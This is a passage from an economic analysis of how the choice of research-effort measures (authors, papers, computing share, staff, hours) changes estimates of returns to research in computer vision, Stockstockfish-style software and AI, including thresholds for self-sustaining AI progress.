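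A modeller could also use papers to measure the technology. To get r from the growth-rate formula, we have to treat the accumulated stock of papers as A. If the yearly number of papers grows at a steady 62.5%, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. Dividing that rate by the growth rate of authors gives an r of 62.5/63.7 = 0.98. If the number of important results grows only as the square root of the number of papers, it grows at half the rate, and using it as A gives an r of 0.49.

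| Measure of effort | Measure of technology | r for computer vision |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Algorithmic efficiency | 1.45 |
| Papers | Algorithmic efficiency | 1.48 |
| Author appearances | Algorithmic efficiency | 1.38 |
| Authors | Stock of papers | 0.98 |
| Authors | Square root of the stock of papers | 0.49 |

The last two rows don't measure how much computer vision improved. Their values would be the same if efficiency had doubled every nine years instead of every nine months. The 0.98 only reflects the nearly constant number of papers per author, and the 0.49 is that value multiplied by an assumed one half, so neither is evidence that computer vision research has diminishing returns.

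The choice between authors and papers matters more in slow-growing fields. In linear programming, an r of 1.51 implies that the number of authors grew only 7.3% a year, so a drift of a few percentage points is comparatively large. With the same trends in papers per author, r would be 1.82 using papers and 1.04 using author appearances. These figures are also only illustrative, because the trends come from a later period than most of the linear programming data.

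How broadly the modeller defines the field matters far more. Growth at 63.7% a year for ten years means almost 600 times as many authors, which is possible because very few papers combined computer vision with deep learning in 2012. But when an established computer vision researcher switched to deep learning, the count gained an author even though that person had been working on the same problem for years.

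Across the eight AI categories that Li and colleagues studied, the number of authors on arXiv grew 29.5% a year. Using that series as the input would raise r for computer vision to 3.1. This definition of the field is probably too broad, because it includes people working on robotics and language. Still, choosing between a narrow and a broad field can change r by a factor of two, while choosing between authors and papers changes it by about 2%.

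r would fall to 1 only if research effort grew as fast as efficiency, at 92.4% a year. The number of authors grew at 63.7% a year, so effort per author would have to make up the remaining 28.7 percentage points. Each author's effort would then rise by 33% a year, to nearly 18 times its starting level after a decade. Longer hours or better training could not raise effort that much, but more computing power might.

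### Adding computing power

An estimate based on authors alone credits people with progress that came partly from more computing for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines the two by weighting the growth of each input by its share of research spending:

growth of effort = (1 − s) × growth of labour + s × growth of computing

Here s is computing's share of the budget. The reasoning is that a laboratory trying to get the most research for its money will move spending between staff and computers until an extra dollar adds as much research on either. If computing takes 30% of the budget at that point, 1% more computing raises research effort by about 0.3%. If laboratories misjudge the value of computing, the weights will be wrong.

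Some evidence suggests that the computing share is unusually high in deep learning. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, report that equipment and software made up about 6% of academic research spending in US science and engineering in 2020, and estimate that research using deep learning would be roughly five times as capital-intensive. The share may be even higher for large companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of developing AI models.

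For the growth of computing, suppose that experiments kept pace with the training of milestone AI models, whose computing use has doubled roughly every six months since the start of the deep learning era. That is growth of 138.6% a year. With authors growing at 63.7%, the computer vision estimates become:

| Computing's share of research spending | Growth of effort | r | r if only labour expands |
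|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 6% | 68.2% | 1.35 | 1.27 |
| 30% | 86.2% | 1.07 | 0.75 |
| Two-thirds | 113.7% | 0.81 | 0.27 |

In the third column, r falls below 1 once computing's share exceeds 38%. The last column applies if AI systems replace researchers while the computing available for experiments stays fixed. Only labour then grows with the technology, so r has to be multiplied by labour's share, 1 − s, and a computing share of 17% is enough to stop progress from accelerating on its own. This may be too pessimistic, because better algorithms can also reduce the computing each experiment needs. If they reduced it in proportion for every experiment, a fixed stock of computers would do more and more research, and the third column would apply.

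These figures probably overstate the effect of computing for the people in the OpenAlex count. Many of them work at universities, where computing budgets are unlikely to have kept up with those for the largest AI models. The formula also assumes constant weights, but if researchers and computers are hard to substitute for one another, the slower-growing input will hold back progress. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily one replaces the other in AI research, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes their attempt as inconclusive.

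Using papers instead of authors doesn't solve the problem, because both counts leave out almost all of the growth in computing. If extra computing had let people write many more papers, fractional output per author would have risen, but it fell slightly.

### Random errors that look like duplicated work

An input series can measure long-run growth accurately and still fluctuate from year to year for reasons unrelated to research. These fluctuations can badly distort estimates of λ while having little effect on estimates of r.

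Suppose a modeller uses yearly data to estimate how a technology's growth rate depends on research effort and on the technology's level. Because effort and technology rise together, the estimate of λ depends on the years when effort departed from its usual relationship with technology. Random errors in the effort series add departures that had no effect on progress. If these errors account for half of the variation in the departures, the estimate of λ will be about half the true value.

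Small random errors in measured effort can substantially lower the estimate of λ when effort and technology move closely together. In the US productivity data, their correlation is 0.974, so only about 5% of the variation in effort is independent of technology. Random errors that added another 5% to the variation in effort would therefore halve the estimate.

Suppose the true λ is 0.8, so a tenfold increase in effort makes progress 6.3 times as fast. A modeller who estimates λ at 0.4 would expect progress to be only 2.5 times as fast and might conclude that most of the extra researchers duplicate one another's work. Erdil and colleagues cite a statistical review by Sequeira and Neves (2020), which found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs at any one time. Noisy measures of effort could explain part of that result.

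Noise in the paper count affects the ratio r = λ/β less than it affects λ or β alone. When growth is nearly steady, the regression attributes some of the effect of research effort to the technology series, which shrinks the estimate of β by the same proportion as λ. If λ falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and β from 1.6 to 0.8, r is still 0.5. A noisy paper count can therefore be good enough for estimating r in steady growth but useless for predicting what happens when research effort suddenly jumps.

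This protection covers only random errors, not a steady drift in the work behind each paper.

### Whether effort has any effect in the data

Dividing one growth rate by another always gives a value for r, even if effort has no effect on progress. Erdil and colleagues tested whether λ is above zero in the US productivity series that Bloom and colleagues assembled for 1948 to 2014. Their best fit was λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, giving an r of about 0.25, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues reported. But they could not reject a λ of zero (p = 0.13). If the number of researchers had no effect on productivity, evidence this strong for an effect would still appear about 13% of the time.

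They also refitted the model to 100 simulated datasets. Six of the fits gave a negative λ, which would mean that more researchers slow progress down. The standard error of r was 17.4 across all the fits, but only 0.056 across those with a positive λ. The apparently precise estimate of r therefore depends on assuming that more researchers speed progress up.

Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data are only weak evidence that researcher numbers affect productivity, and that this strengthens the criticism from Guzey and colleagues. The result doesn't show that research is useless, because effort and productivity rose so closely together that the test would have trouble detecting even a large effect. Someone who believes, for reasons other than these data, that research drives productivity can still use the estimate of r.

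A single progress figure for each of the four software fields is not enough to run this test. The starting range for λ excluded zero and negative values, so the estimates of r assume that authors drive progress and do not test whether they do.

### When dividing growth rates goes wrong

There is better data for the chess engine Stockfish, whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests completed each day. They converted gains in playing strength into equivalent savings in computing, which gave them 255 observations of progress. With these data, they could reject a λ of zero (p = 0.004).

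Efficiency grew at 55% a year and the number of tests at 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives r = 2.4. The fitted model gives λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83. An r of 2.4 suggests that progress would speed up if research effort kept pace with the technology, while an r of 0.83 suggests that it would slow down. However, the fitted r has a standard error of 0.15, so it is not significantly below 1.

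The simple ratio fails because it assumes steady growth. Solving the law of motion shows how long a technology takes to settle down:

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ × (the sum of I^λ over the period from t₁ to t₂)

If effort grows at a constant rate g_I, the right-hand side eventually grows at λ × g_I, and the influence of the starting level A(t₁) fades at the same rate. For Stockfish, that rate is 0.39 × 23%, or about 9% a year, so the influence takes about eleven years to shrink by two-thirds, but the data cover only about a decade.

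With the fitted values, effort growing at 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only 0.83 × 23%, or 19% a year. Much of the observed 55% growth was therefore probably temporary. A project that starts with plenty of easy improvements can progress quickly for years before slowing to its sustainable rate. Stockfish also improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers introduced a neural network to evaluate positions.

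This also helps explain why the two estimates of r agree for only some of the software fields. With the median λ of 1.41, computer vision would settle down within a year or two because its number of authors grew so quickly, and dividing growth rates gives almost the same r as the full model. Linear programming would need about eleven years, more than half of the period covered, and its two estimates differ by 0.43. The Bayesian model's starting assumptions probably account for some of the difference.

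The simple ratio can also be too low if a technology starts out so advanced that effort takes years to catch up. The fitted value could be wrong too, because volunteers may run more tests when Stockfish is improving quickly. Erdil and colleagues looked for an outside cause of changes in testing that would let them separate the effect of testing on progress from the effect of progress on testing, but did not find a suitable one.

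### Inputs in recent models of AI progress

Not all recent models measure effort by counting authors or papers. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* uses the computing behind 151 published deep learning models and the skill of the people who built them, which a neural network estimates from their publication records. Besiroglu and colleagues report that this network explains 60–80% of the variation in publication-related outcomes, compared with less than 20% for standard linear models.

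This measure of skill is more informative than a headcount because it can distinguish a student's first paper from the work of an experienced team. But a measure that predicts publication success doesn't necessarily measure the ability to improve a technology. If skilled teams tend to have more computers, errors in the skill measure could also make computing look more important than it is, because the regression would attribute some of the effect of skill to computers.

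*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses staff numbers and computing at leading AI companies. It asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or training computing. The answer depends on how strongly better AI systems raise research effort, and its rough calculation has these steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency triples every year, according to Ho and colleagues.
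2. Company staff grew two- to threefold a year and computing capacity about 3.3-fold, so research effort also roughly triples.
3. Dividing the two growth rates gives an r of 1.
4. Raising efficiency by a factor of 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
5. Progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 1/(6.5 × r), or 15%.

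Engineers at Anthropic reported that the company's AI model made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 index points gained since early 2025, that is about 9% per point. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and AI progress has not yet reached the threshold, though it may be getting closer.

That conclusion doesn't survive a switch to publication data. The next table leaves every other step unchanged:

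| Measure of research effort | Growth a year | r | Required gain per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff and computing | 110% | 1.0 | 15% |
| Authors on computer vision and deep learning | 63.7% | 1.7 | 9% |
| Authors in arXiv's AI categories | 29.5% | 3.7 | 4% |
| Papers in arXiv's AI categories | 28.8% | 3.8 | 4% |

With computer vision authors as the input, the reported 9% gain is almost exactly at the threshold. With either arXiv series, the gain is well above the threshold, and even a twofold rise in productivity would just be enough. The modeller would conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has already begun.

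However, the publication series are the wrong input for this purpose because they leave out computing and company staff who don't publish. Giving equal weight to arXiv's AI authors and computing capacity would make effort grow at about 75% a year. The required gain would then be about 10%, and the original conclusion would narrowly hold. Faster efficiency growth could also overturn that conclusion without any change to the input. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho now guesses, instead of threefold, r is 2.1 and the required gain is only 7%.

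Staff numbers are an imperfect measure too, because they include salespeople and lawyers. The calculation also leaves out growth in the computing that AI systems use to do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Including this computing would raise the growth of effort and lower r, but nobody outside the company knows how much weight to give it. Such a sudden increase would also make the simple ratio unreliable, because the ratio requires steady growth.

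Some forecasts, such as Davidson and Houlden's (2025) *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also estimate how fast and how far progress would accelerate. These estimates are even more sensitive to r than predictions of whether progress accelerates at all. Suppose λ is 1, effort rises in proportion to the technology, and r stays constant while the technology doubles ten times. If r is 1.45, progress ends up 8.6 times as fast as at the start. If r is 1.07, as in the version with 30% of spending on computing, it ends up only about 1.6 times as fast. If r is 0.81, it slows to about a fifth of its original speed.

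### Recording hours instead

A more direct approach is to ask people how long their improvements took. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods produced an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed.

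A 33-fold speedup equals about 350 successive gains of 1%, so the total comes to roughly 5,600 hours, or about three years of full-time work. The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. A count of the 82 successful improvements would miss those attempts.

METR says its estimate is very uncertain. A single average also can't show whether improvements are getting harder to find, because that requires comparing early and late gains. If λ is 1 and a 1% gain took 8 hours at first but 24 hours after training had become 33 times as fast, β would be log 3 / log 33, or 0.31, and r would be about 3.2. If the later gain took 240 hours instead, β would be 0.97 and r about 1.03. A modeller with records of the hours spent on each improvement, including time spent on failed ideas, could make this calculation without assuming anything about the work behind a paper.
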